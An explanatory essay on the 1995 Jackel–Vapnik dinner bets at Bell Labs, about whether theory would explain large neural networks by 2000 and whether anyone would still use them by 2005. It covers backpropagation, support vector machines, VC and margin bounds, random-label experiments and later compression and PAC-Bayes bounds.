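# Neural network proponents' forecasts and wagers in the 1990s and 2000s

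## Neural networks and support vector machines in the mid-1990s

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units joined by connections. A computer sets the strengths of these connections, called weights, by learning from data. Such networks underlie most of what people now call artificial intelligence, but in the 1990s and 2000s many machine learning specialists expected other methods to replace them. A smaller number expected the networks to win. Both sides made forecasts, and in March 1995 two colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, bet dinners on theirs. Larry Jackel bet that theory would explain large networks by 2000, and Vladimir Vapnik bet that nobody would be using them by 2005. Vapnik was the leading advocate of a rival method, the support vector machine (SVM), which researchers in Jackel's department had developed.

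### How a multi-layer network learns

The department's best-known task was reading handwritten digits. A neural network for this task takes a grid of pixel brightnesses as input. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every brightness by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a curved function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on up to an output layer, which might have one unit per digit. Researchers call the layers between the input and the output hidden layers. Without the curved functions, a stack of layers could do no more than a single linear layer.

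Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. In the standard version, which Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set out for readers of both statistics and neural computation, the aim is to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

E = Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ its correct answer and f(xᵢ) the network's output. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how each weight should change to bring E down. First the network computes its output, and the program compares that with the right answer. Then the program works backwards from the top layer, using the chain rule of calculus. Write δₖ for how strongly E responds to the summed input of unit k. For a unit j one layer down,

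δⱼ = g′(aⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

where aⱼ is the summed input of unit j, g′ is the slope of the curve at that point and wₖⱼ is the weight from j to k. A hidden unit therefore takes a share of the blame in proportion to its influence on the units above it. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers E, and the cycle repeats many times over the training set.

Several people found this procedure independently. Geoffrey Hinton, who was one of them, said in his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis probably contained the first proper version. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 by showing that the hidden layers learn useful features that nobody designed. Hinton described his own example to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026). He turned family trees into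 triples (a person, a relationship, another person) and trained a network to predict the third term from the first two. He had 112 triples and kept 8 for testing. To predict the third term, the network had to learn its own set of features describing each person.

A convolutional network assumes that a stroke is the same wherever it appears in an image. Each unit takes input from only a small patch, and all units of one kind share the same weights, which amounts to sliding one small filter across the whole image. A hundred ordinary units, each connected to every pixel of a 16-by-16 image, need 25,600 weights, while a 5-by-5 filter needs 25 regardless of image size. Yann LeCun, who developed these networks in the late 1980s, took the layout from neuroscientists' work on the visual cortex and from Japanese models of it, which were not trained end to end with backpropagation.

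### What a support vector machine does differently

An SVM learns only one layer of weights. The designer first chooses a fixed expansion of the input into a large number of features, φ(x), and training never alters it. For a two-class problem with answers yᵢ of +1 or −1, the SVM then looks for the flat boundary w·φ(x) + b = 0 that separates the classes with the widest possible gap. In the simplest case that means making ‖w‖² as small as possible subject to

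yᵢ (w·φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

and the width of the gap is 2/‖w‖.

There can be a great many features because the program never has to list them. It needs only the dot products φ(x)·φ(x′), and for suitable choices of φ, a simple formula called the kernel computes these directly from the raw inputs. For example, squaring the dot product of two 256-pixel images has the same effect as comparing them on all 32,896 products of pairs of pixels. The trained classifier scores a new image by its similarity to certain training examples, each with its own weight. In his lecture, Hinton described this as a second way to view the same machine, and pointed out that under either description the features are fixed and only one layer adapts.

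LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues noted in a joint abstract, *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, that training a neural network minimizes a non-convex function, while training an SVM minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints. A network's error surface can have many valleys, and where training ends up depends on the starting weights and the skill of whoever runs it. The SVM's surface is a bowl with one lowest point, so two laboratories with the same data and settings should get the same answer.

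SVMs also had a theory behind them, and Vapnik had been building it since his years in the Soviet Union. With Alexey Chervonenkis he had defined a measure of complexity, the VC dimension h: the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries in n dimensions, h is n + 1. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a 1991 conference paper, explained to the neural network community how h leads to a generalization bound, a proved upper limit on the error a model will make on new data. With probability 1 − η, for every model in the class at once,

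true error < training error + √[(h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln η) / ℓ]

where ℓ is the number of training examples. The bound holds whatever distribution the data come from, and it pays for that generality by being loose. For a flat boundary on 256 raw pixels, with 9,709 examples and 95% confidence, the square root comes to about 0.38, which allows an error rate 38 percentage points above the one seen in training. Vapnik acknowledged that this was a worst case and gave a tighter version for small errors. He drew a practical rule from the bound all the same: choose the model for which training error and the complexity term have the lowest sum. A wide-margin classifier fits that programme well, since a wide gap keeps effective complexity down even when the features run to thousands.

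### Jackel's department

Researchers working on neural networks and on support vector machines shared offices at Bell Labs in Holmdel, New Jersey. Jackel headed adaptive systems research there and was the main organizer of an annual workshop at Snowbird, Utah, where much of the small neural network community met. LeCun joined him in October 1988 from Hinton's group in Toronto, bringing finished code for convolutional networks. The department had a big computer and a collection of about 7,000 handwritten zip-code digits, which was considered huge at the time. LeCun recalled in an interview with Mitchell in *Machine Learning* that within two months his networks were beating every earlier result on those digits. Product groups at Bell Labs took an interest, and the work led to commercial check readers. Léon Bottou, who as a student in France had written the underlying simulator with LeCun, later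 joined the department.

The SVM also came out of Bell Labs. Isabelle Guyon, who had compared neural networks with kernel methods for her 1989 doctorate in Paris, shared an office there with Vapnik and had "heated discussions" with him. Guyon recalls in *Data Mining History* that, three months before the couple was due to move to Berkeley, her husband Bernhard Boser, who was building special hardware for neural networks, decided to program an algorithm that Vapnik had invented in the 1960s. The first, linear version did well, and Vapnik proposed adding products of features. Guyon suggested doing this with a kernel, a trick from an old Soviet method called potential functions. Vapnik resisted at first because the method's inventors had belonged to a competing team at his institute in Moscow, but Boser tried it anyway in 1991. LeCun says that Vapnik, Guyon, Boser and Corinna Cortes wrote the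 first SVM papers.

Several of these people worked on both sides. Boser and Jackel were co-authors of LeCun's 1990 paper on the digit network, and Vapnik used the same network to demonstrate his theory. He reported that plain backpropagation had reached an error rate of 5.1% on a postal test set where people made about 2.5% errors. Training methods that also limited complexity brought the same architecture's error rate down to 4.1% and 3.95%. Bottou got the best result, 3.3%, by fitting the predictor locally around each test image. Vapnik thanked Jackel, Bottou and their colleague Sara Solla for helping to make the paper intelligible to neural network researchers. So when Jackel and Vapnik bet against each other, both knew at first hand how well the networks performed, but they didn't agree on why.

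### When the skepticism set in

Doubts about networks were in print before the bets. Geman and colleagues concluded in 1992 that networks of the current kind were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception". Their reasoning was statistical. Measured against the best possible predictor, a trained model's expected squared error splits into two parts:

expected error = bias² + variance

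Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the training sets one might have drawn, and it is large when the model has the wrong form. Variance is how much the trained model changes from one training set to the next, and it is large when the model is very flexible. A network with few built-in assumptions has low bias and high variance, and reducing the variance requires training sets that Geman and colleagues considered prohibitively large. They argued that faster hardware would not help and that researchers would have to build the right assumptions into the design. Jackel communicated the paper to the journal *Neural Computation*, so he presumably knew this argument well when he made his wager.

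Two of the three, Bienenstock and Geman (1994), returned to the subject in a statistics journal. In *Comment*, they wrote that unconstrained object recognition needs representations that barely change with pose, shape or lighting, and that learning these from examples was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets". They treated handwritten digits as a special, easy case where looking up the most similar training example did about as well. They also tried to account for the "fantastic growth" of the field, and noted that statistics departments complained of a shortage of good graduate students while neural modeling drew top ones. In the next comment in the same issue, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that hype about the brain had put him off at first, but that five years of going to the meetings and refereeing the papers had changed his mind. He had found pragmatic people who would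 use any method that lowered the error rate.

In 1994, skepticism about neural networks was respectable but not yet a consensus. Opinion seems to have turned against them in the second half of the decade. According to Hinton's lecture, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, although psychologists still used it for modeling and companies still used it for tasks such as detecting credit card fraud. SVMs required less expertise, gave repeatable results and had better theory. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give a similar explanation, that multi-layer models were hard to get working robustly and simpler ones performed about as well.

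The most specific evidence concerns Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the field's main conference. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reported that the conference's organizers had pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. This account is much closer to the events than Hinton's lecture, but it is second-hand, and the correlation could reflect prejudice or a run of weak papers using an ageing label. Simard was also not neutral, since he had worked on neural networks with LeCun at Bell Labs.

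LeCun remembers the period more harshly. He told Mitchell that kernel methods and Bayesian networks (graphs of probabilistic dependencies between variables) took over machine learning and made neural networks a "topic of mockery". He and his allies later adopted the name "deep learning" partly for that reason. From about 1996 until 2002 he worked mainly on image compression rather than neural networks, which partly supports his account. But he also blames the change on the break-up of AT&T, which cut his group off from the engineers who turned its research into products.

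Hinton and LeCun were both proponents looking back after the argument had gone their way, so they may well remember the opposition as more solid than it was. Mitchell, who made his name in other branches of machine learning and was also speaking in 2026, agrees with them on the main point, saying that the community "kind of scoffed at neural networks for several decades". Skeptics' own words from the crucial years are harder to find, and the plainest are from later. The December 2008 blog post *statistics vs machine learning fight* called "neural network" a "highly deceptive term" and the training algorithm overhyped, and it reads as if the writer expected readers to agree. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a Princeton course in autumn 2008 in which both the lecture and the textbook left a graduate student thinking of neural networks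 as a backwater.

In *La revanche des neurones*, the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched the Web of Science, a database of scientific literature, for terms from neural networks and from symbolic AI, the older approach that works with explicit rules and logic. They found that the neural network literature was clearly the larger of the two from the mid-1990s, when, by Hinton's account, serious researchers were leaving neural networks. The comparison doesn't show how neural networks stood against SVMs, and the search covered every discipline that used the terms. But it does suggest that the people who gave up on neural networks were mostly machine learning specialists, the ones who ran conferences like NIPS, while many scientists and engineers elsewhere kept publishing about them.

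## The two Bell Labs wagers and what their terms implied

Jackel and Vapnik made their bets in March 1995, before most machine learning researchers had turned away from neural networks. They bet dinners and recorded both bets in one document. Hinton got the document from someone else and went through its terms at the end of his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, where he showed it. The lecture slides, *The ups and downs of backpropagation* by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, label it a historical document from AT&T's Adaptive Systems Research Department, which Jackel headed.

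Jackel had reason to back neural networks. Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* describes how the department's researchers and company executives told the press about machines that reproduced feats of perception. But Jackel was also Vapnik's boss, and SVMs had been developed on the same corridor. Muller's *Deep Learning* (2018) estimates that about 30 of the some 6,000 employees in the Holmdel building around 1990 were machine learning researchers. Guyon remembers the group as "very stimulating and competitive". Jackel and Vapnik knew each other well and were presumably betting partly for fun.

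### What each man bet

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Understanding meant having a theory that gave the conditions under which the networks can be expected to work and bounds on their errors. Vapnik bet that people wouldn't have one by then, and added a clause that he would still win if he was the one who figured it out.

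In the second wager, Vapnik bet Jackel that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks like those, trained with backpropagation.

The first bet was premised on the networks working. Vapnik could hardly have disputed that, since he had reported the digit network's error rates himself four years earlier. The two men disagreed about whether anyone would explain why the networks worked before the bet's deadline.

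A lot depends on what counts as a bound. In answers collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun pointed out in 2014 that neural networks have a finite VC dimension and therefore already have generalization bounds. If any bound at all had been enough, Jackel would have won on the day he signed. But LeCun added that these bounds are terrible and of no practical use, and that the same goes for the bounds on SVMs. Vapnik's 1991 formula shows how bad they can be. Take a network whose VC dimension equals its number of training examples. The complexity term is then

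√(ln 2 + 1) ≈ 1.30

so the formula guarantees only that the true error rate will be less than 130 percentage points above the training error, which is no guarantee at all. Getting that term down to 5 points would take roughly 4,000 training examples for every unit of VC dimension. Jackel must have meant something tighter, a bound that accounts for the success people were actually seeing. How tight is a matter of judgment, and a bet between friends can leave that open in a way that a bet between strangers can't.

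"Big" and "large" are also imprecise. Muller's slides put the group's original digit database at about 300 examples, which the researchers saw was too small for benchmarking. The 7,000 or so zip-code digits were a large data set by that standard, but by Hinton's standard in 2012, the labelled data sets of the period were hundreds of times too small. A theory of why 1995's big networks did well on 1995's large data sets might not have explained the networks that came later.

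The words "like those" create a similar difficulty in the second bet. LeCun told Piatetsky (2014), in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, that many recent applications used purely supervised backpropagation and were "not very different" from the networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the same answer he listed what had changed: much larger and deeper networks, fast graphics processors, millions of examples and a few new tricks. The old kind of network died out if likeness is judged by size, but not if it is judged by training method. A retelling in which Vapnik simply predicted the end of neural networks omits "like those" and so attributes to him a broader claim than the one he bet on.

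"Nobody" is the strictest term in either bet, because a single user is enough to refute it. Suppose that 100 groups were using such networks in 1995 and that each had a 95% chance of giving them up within ten years. If the groups decided independently, the chance that all 100 would give them up is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. In practice, a clearly better method would lead most of them to switch together, but there are nearly always a few holdouts, and even one would have lost Vapnik the bet. He may have expected Jackel to read the word loosely, as "nobody worth mentioning".

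### The odds the bets implied

If each man stakes a dinner of the same value, a bettor gains on average only when he thinks he is more likely to win than to lose. Call Jackel's probability of winning P. He expects to gain P dinners and lose 1 − P, for a net gain of

P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1

which is positive only when P is above one half.

For the first bet, P is smaller than the probability that a theory would appear, because of Vapnik's clause. Let t be the probability of a satisfactory theory by 2000, and v the probability that Vapnik would be its author if it came. Then Jackel wins with probability t(1 − v), and he needed

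t(1 − v) > ½

If Jackel gave Vapnik no chance of being the author, he could expect to profit as long as he thought a theory was more than 50% likely to appear. But Vapnik had spent decades on this sort of theory and worked down the hall from the networks in question. If Jackel thought there was a 25% chance that Vapnik would be the author of any theory that appeared, he needed a theory to be more than 67% likely. At a 40% chance, he needed more than 83%. If he thought Vapnik at least as likely to be the author as everyone else combined, he could not expect to profit. On this reasoning, Jackel was very confident that a theory was coming and fairly confident that it would come from someone else.

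We can infer much less about Vapnik, because betting "no" under these terms is only weak evidence that he expected no theory. Suppose he thought a theory was 80% likely and, if one was found, gave himself an even chance of being the one to find it. He would then have put Jackel's chance of winning at 40%, and would have been right to take the bet even though he expected a theory.

The clause also meant that Vapnik, the person best placed to find the theory, would not have to buy dinner for finding it. That would have been a trivial deterrent, and he may have added the clause as a joke. It also left room for argument, since much of the department's work was joint. If Vapnik had found half of the theory with a colleague, or if a stranger had derived it from VC dimension, the two men would have had to decide whether Vapnik had figured it out.

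The second bet has no such clause. Vapnik needed to think it more than 50% likely that nobody would be using these networks in 2005, and Jackel that somebody would. Read literally, the terms committed Vapnik to a much stronger claim, since Jackel could take his side while believing that networks would survive only in a few niche industrial uses.

All of this assumes that each man cared only about winning a dinner, and that is hard to believe. Suppose that making the bet was worth something in itself, for the fun of it or for the chance to show conviction in front of colleagues, and call that value e, measured in dinners. The condition for accepting becomes

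2P − 1 + e > 0, or P > (1 − e)/2

If the fun of betting was worth half a dinner, a 25% chance of winning was enough to justify the wager. If it was worth slightly more than a whole dinner, either man could have signed even if he was sure he would lose. If the two men ate together, the loser might also have enjoyed the meal, which would further lower the chance of winning he needed.

The two bets may also have been a package. Hinton said that Vapnik made the second one "in turn", which suggests that each man put up the claim he cared about and accepted the other's in exchange. In that case Jackel needed only his total expected gain to be positive:

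(2P₁ − 1) + (2P₂ − 1) > 0, or P₁ + P₂ > 1

where P₁ and P₂ are his chances of winning the first and second bets. If he was 90% sure that somebody would still be using networks in 2005, which would have been a reasonable thing to think, he could accept the package with anything over 10% on the first bet. The same arithmetic applies to Vapnik, whose long shot on "nobody" could have been the price of a first bet he thought he would almost certainly win.

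The figure of more than 50% rests on the simplest assumptions about the bets, and modest changes to those assumptions lower it considerably. The wagers are better evidence of which side each man was on than of how sure he was. They are still useful because researchers rarely commit themselves even this far. In *Betting on Bets*, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker report that almost nobody sent them a bet during the three years they solicited scientific bets from AI researchers for a magazine column, although everyone they met approved of the idea.

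### Understanding and use

Together the two bets ask whether anyone would understand these networks by 2000 and whether anyone would still use them in 2005. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Somebody still uses them in 2005 | Nobody uses them in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| **A theory by 2000** | Jackel wins both bets | Jackel wins the first, Vapnik the second |
| **No theory by 2000** | Vapnik wins the first, Jackel the second | Vapnik wins both bets |

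Vapnik would also win the first bet in the top row if he found the theory himself. Jackel bet on yes for both questions, and Vapnik on no for both. Neither had to believe that his own pair of answers was more likely than not, since someone who gives 60% to each of two independent events gives only 36% to both happening.

Vapnik probably did not regard the two questions as independent. LeCun, who often argued with him about networks and SVMs, told Piatetsky that Vapnik "really believes in his bounds" and was worried that networks had no comparably good means of capacity control, which limits how complex a function a model can learn. An SVM with a narrow enough kernel can always fit its training set perfectly. But the designer can widen the kernel, and the theory connects that choice, together with the number of training examples the classifier relies on, to the error on new data. Someone who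 trusts a learning method because it has this kind of control would fairly naturally expect people to drop a method without such a theory once they have something better.

Jackel's two positions are also coherent. If a method keeps working, people will keep using it, and someone will eventually explain why it works. But Jackel needed the explanation within five years, and a method's continued use doesn't imply that an explanation will come that soon.

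Neither man bet on the bottom left cell, use without understanding. LeCun defended something close to it in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, a set of slides from December 2007. He argued that researchers should not be afraid of methods without theoretical guarantees if the methods have been shown to work. His main example was stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights after a few examples at a time. He said it had no good guarantees but overwhelming evidence in its favour. He also presented an object recognition test with 291,600 training images, in which the objects were shifted and surrounded by clutter. An SVM misclassified 43.3% of the test images, and a convolutional network using stereo image pairs misclassified 7.8%. LeCun commented that the VC bounds "don't seem to help".

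He was a partisan and chose the test himself. His slides also report that the error rate fell to 5.9% when he replaced the convolutional network's last layer with a trained SVM, a combination neither bet allowed for. Jackel and Vapnik had bet on whether people would understand and use neural networks, not on whether networks would beat SVMs. A laboratory running this hybrid in 2005 would therefore have counted against Vapnik on the second bet, even though the hybrid used his own method for the final classification.

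LeCun's complaint to Mitchell lends some support to Vapnik's link between theory and use. LeCun said that researchers had stopped working on neural networks, despite their good performance, because the theory was unsatisfactory, and had moved to methods whose theory was easier. He considers that a serious mistake in method. But if he is right about the cause, the lack of a satisfactory theory drove many machine learning researchers away, much as one would expect from Vapnik's position, though some stayed.

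### Hinton's verdict

Hinton told his audience in 2012 that both men had been wrong. There was no adequate theory by 2000, and people were still using big networks trained with backpropagation in 2005. That puts the outcome in the bottom left cell, although both judgments depend on how one reads the terms discussed above.

Jackel and Vapnik each won one wager. Jackel lost the bet on theory because he was wrong about how quickly theorists would explain neural networks, but he won the bet on use because he correctly expected the method to last. Vapnik was right that the explanation wouldn't come by 2000 and wrong about whether the method would survive without it. "Both wrong" is a fair description of the claims they put forward, but it makes their errors sound more alike than they were.

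Hinton then said that the networks had been held back by practical limits, namely slow computers and small data sets, rather than by the lack of a good theory or any basic hopelessness. This may well be correct, but the bets were about something else. Jackel's bet assumed that networks were already succeeding, not that they needed a theory to succeed. Vapnik could have thought networks quite good and still expected everyone to have moved on to something better within ten years. One slide from the same lecture is headed "Why Support Vector Machines were never a good bet" for AI tasks that need good representations, but neither man had wagered on that claim.

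By Hinton's verdict, Jackel owed Vapnik a dinner in 2000, and Vapnik owed Jackel one in 2005. Hinton did not mention who paid.

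## Would theory explain large neural networks by 2000?

Jackel had bet on a theory that would supply conditions and bounds. The conditions would have to let an engineer judge, before training a large network, whether it was likely to work on a given task with a given amount of data. The bounds would have to set a fairly low ceiling on its error rate on new examples. If a network misreads 1% of new digits, a proof that it misreads at most 90% is correct but explains almost nothing.

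Breiman, the statistician who had warmed to the neural network community by 1994, listed questions about neural networks that nobody could yet answer in a 1995 essay prompted by refereeing papers for NIPS. He asked why networks with huge numbers of weights don't overfit, meaning fit the accidents of the training set at the expense of new examples. He also asked how many parameters such a network effectively has, why backpropagation doesn't end up in a poor local minimum, and when one should stop training. He had no stake in the dinner bet, so his questions are a reasonable test of whether a theory had arrived.

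### The VC bound on a real network

The standard theory tied the amount of data to the number of weights. Baum and Haussler, in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), considered networks of on-off units, with N units and W weights. They proved that a network that fits its training set well will have an error rate of at most ε on new examples if the number of training examples is of the order of

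(W/ε) log(N/ε)

Without the logarithm, a target of 10% errors requires about ten examples per weight, and a target of 1% requires about a hundred.

Working networks were trained on far less data than that. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described LeNet-5, a convolutional network at the core of a commercial check reader. It had 60,000 weights, and they trained it on 60,000 images of digits, though the rule of thumb requires 6 million. It misread 0.35% of the training images and 0.95% of 10,000 test images.

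Vapnik's 1991 formula fares no better. Nobody knows LeNet-5's VC dimension h exactly, but setting it equal to the number of weights is probably generous to the theory, since the known estimates for multi-layer networks grow at least that fast. That makes h equal to the number of examples, the case already worked out, in which the complexity term is 1.30 and the formula guarantees nothing. (Strictly, the formula covers only two classes, so one should picture a network that decides whether or not a digit is a 4.)

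Now suppose that the network used only a hundredth of that capacity, so that h is 600. At 95% confidence the term becomes

√[(600(ln 200 + 1) − ln 0.05) / 60,000] ≈ 0.25

which is still about 26 times the error rate on the test images. Vapnik also had a version for small training errors. If v is the training error and a is the square of the complexity term, then

true error < v + 2a(1 + √(1 + v/a))

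With h at 600, this gives a ceiling of about 26%, which is no improvement. The ceiling falls to 0.95% only when h is about 5, but even a single flat boundary on LeNet-5's 32-by-32 input has an h of 1,025. So the problem was not just a pessimistic estimate of the network's capacity.

People in the field knew the bounds were loose. *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992) reported experiments in which the average performance of networks trained on simple functions was in some cases significantly better than the worst case the theory allows.

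The bound also rises with the number of weights, but measured error did not always rise with it. LeCun and colleagues trained ordinary networks, without the convolutional layout, on the same digits. One with 300 hidden units (roughly 240,000 weights) misread 4.7% of the test images, and one with 1,000 hidden units (roughly 800,000 weights) misread 4.5%. The difference is small, but the VC account gives no reason to expect a network with more than three times as many weights to do as well. LeCun and colleagues wrote that it "remains somewhat of a mystery" how networks with so many free parameters reach such low test errors.

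They guessed that training tends to shrink the weights in the first passes through the data, and that a network with small weights behaves like a simple linear one. They thought the weights then grow, and the network's capacity grows with them. If so, gradient descent would be accidentally applying Vapnik's principle of limiting complexity. They added that a better theoretical understanding was "definitely needed". The paper dates from April 1998, three years into the bet. LeCun and Bottou had both worked in Jackel's department, so they would surely have heard of a satisfactory theory if one had existed.

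### Bartlett's theorem

The best candidate for Jackel's theory came from Peter Bartlett of the Australian National University. He presented it in a 1996 NIPS paper, in which he argued that how large a network's weights are matters more for generalization than how many of them there are. The full version, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, appeared in an engineering journal in March 1998.

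The VC bound uses only the number of training examples that a network gets wrong. But a network's output is a number, and for two classes the program reads off only its sign. Bartlett also used its size. Call an answer distinctly correct if it has the right sign and is at least γ away from zero. Then, with probability 1 − δ, for every network in the class at once,

true error < share of training examples not distinctly correct + √[(2/ℓ)(d ln(50eℓ/d) log₂(1250ℓ) + ln(4/δ))]

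where ℓ is again the number of training examples. The quantity d is the fat-shattering dimension, a relative of the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way while keeping each output a set distance (here γ/16) on the required side of a reference level. A network with tiny weights may manage every labelling by a hair's breadth, which counts towards its VC dimension, but few of them by a clear distance.

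Bartlett then worked out how large d can be for a network with L layers. Let B be the largest input value, n the number of inputs and A a cap on the total size of the weights feeding any one unit. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

d ≤ B² (cA)^(L(L+1)) log n / γ^(2L)

This limit doesn't depend on the number of units or weights. An engineer can add any number of hidden units without raising it, provided that the weights into each unit stay small in total. d is finite even for some classes of network whose VC dimension is infinite.

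This was real progress on Breiman's questions. Networks with too many weights can avoid overfitting if the weights are small, and d is one measure of a network's effective number of parameters. The theorem also supports two tricks practitioners already used, early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). It doesn't address local minima, whose harmlessness LeCun and colleagues still called a theoretical mystery in 1998. But it fits their guess about training fairly well, because both explanations depend on small weights.

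As a source of numbers, however, the theorem was hopeless. Take LeNet-5's 60,000 examples, 95% confidence and the smallest value of d that is of any interest, namely 1. The second term is then

√[(2/60,000)(15.9 × 26.2 + 4.4)] ≈ 0.12

So with that much data the theorem can't guarantee an error rate below 12% for any network, however small its weights. Once d passes about 100, the term exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Doubling A multiplies the limit on d by 64 in a two-layer network, and by 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, in a seven-layer one. The constant c has no stated value, so nobody could have calculated the limit for a particular network.

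Bartlett offered the results as "a plausible explanation" of why networks generalize, provided that networks in real applications have small weights and small training errors, which he didn't measure.

### Settling the first bet

Jackel could still have argued that he had won. He had asked for conditions and bounds, and Bartlett's theorem gives both. Its bound holds if the weights are small and the training answers are correct by a clear margin. The theorem appeared before the bet fell due, whether that was at the start of 2000 or in March.

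But the VC bounds also had the right form, and they already existed when he signed, so the numbers have to matter too. An upper bound on error that can't go below 12% doesn't explain an error rate of 1%. The theorem also depends on the size of the weights and the confidence of the answers, which are known only after training, so an engineer can't use it to decide beforehand whether a network is worth building.

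Even on a lenient reading, Jackel might have had trouble collecting. Bartlett credits Vapnik with first using the size of the outputs to estimate performance more precisely, though only for linear classifiers. Vapnik's 1991 paper had also listed weight decay, which keeps the overall size of the weights below a cap, among the ways to control a network's capacity. If Bartlett's theorem was the explanation, Vapnik could have invoked his side clause and claimed that he had at least helped figure it out. That would have been a stretch, since Bartlett did the hard part for multi-layer networks.

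Vapnik won the first bet, and it wasn't very close.

### Random labels

Theorists kept looking for measures of simplicity that would give useful bounds, but for a long time had little success. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective post on the forum LessWrong, describes a mood of cautious optimism in early 2016. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had built a new complexity measure from the sizes of the weights. Hardt, Recht and Singer had proved that removing one training example barely changes the outputs of a network trained for a small number of small steps, which also limits overfitting.

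Later that year Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, published *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They replaced the correct labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained standard networks on them as usual. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly without much extra training. On ImageNet, which is far larger, a network reached 95.2% accuracy on randomly labelled training images. The usual measures against overfitting did little to prevent this memorization.

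Bounds that depend on the class of networks, and not on the labels, cannot explain why large networks generalize well. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels makes no errors in training but is wrong on 90% of new images, since it can only guess. Such a bound must allow for that gap of 90 percentage points, and it must allow the same gap when the labels are correct, although the network then generalizes well. No refinement of VC dimension can fix this, because the same network and training procedure produced both results.

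Bartlett's theorem partly escapes this objection, because one can apply it to the weights that training produced, and a network may need larger weights to memorize noise. But Zhang and colleagues also found that preprocessing handwritten digits to give them more dimensions produced a linear classifier with larger weights and fewer errors on new digits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on error, but it weakens the idea that small weights are *the* reason networks generalize.

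The post acknowledges that its title exaggerates, since no single paper kills a field. But the experiments showed that one could not deduce the error rate of networks like these by measuring their capacity, which is the approach Jackel was presumably counting on in 1995.

### Bounds from compression

Some theorists had a way round the problem, and parts of it were old. Instead of asking how many functions a network could represent, one can ask how simple the function is that it ended up with. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out the simplest version. Before seeing any data, assign each possible trained network a probability P, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

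true error < training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2ℓ]

The formula now depends on the P of the chosen network instead of the size of the class. A sensible choice of P gives higher probability to networks with shorter descriptions. If the trained network fits into a file of C bits, then ln(1/P) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. One can then train a network, measure its training error, compress it, and put the file size into the formula.

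At 32 bits per weight, LeNet-5's 60,000 weights take up 1.92 million bits, which makes the added term 3.3, too large to be useful. If someone could compress the network to 1,000 bytes without harming its accuracy, the term would fall to 0.22. But if the network had memorized random labels for all 60,000 digits, its file would have to hold about 199,000 bits, because random labels can't be compressed and each takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The term would then be at least 1.07, so the formula would correctly guarantee nothing. The formula can therefore distinguish these two cases, which the VC bound could not.

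A related framework, PAC-Bayes, does better by covering many similar networks together, which saves the bits needed to specify each weight exactly. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used it to compute non-vacuous bounds, meaning bounds low enough to rule something out, for networks with far more weights than training examples. According to Wilson, their bounds were informative for networks trained on real digits and vacuous for networks trained on noisy ones. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues proved an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of weights, which is several times the error rate of a good network but far below the 90% expected from random guessing. Since then, Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues have extended the method to language models with billions of weights.

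Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. The simple bound above goes back to work from 1984, and PAC-Bayes appeared in 1999, just before Jackel's deadline. Some researchers weren't puzzled in 1995. Wilson quotes David MacKay, who wrote that year that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Wilson also traces double descent to papers from 1989 and 1991, one of them by LeCun. In double descent, the error on new data falls as a model grows, rises around the size at which the model can just fit its training set, and then falls again.

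He uses ordinary polynomials to make the point. Fit a curve with terms up to x¹⁵⁰, but add a penalty that grows with the order of the term:

loss = misfit + Σ gʲ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and g is greater than 1. The model can fit anything, including pure noise, yet it uses the high powers only when the data force it to. If the points lie on a straight line, it draws a straight line. Geman and colleagues had argued in 1992 that a flexible model must either suffer from high variance or have the right assumptions built in. Wilson's reply is that a mild preference for simple answers can do the work of a rigid assumption, and that bias and variance can both be low. This is a good answer to their general argument, although it leaves open why neural networks should have such a preference.

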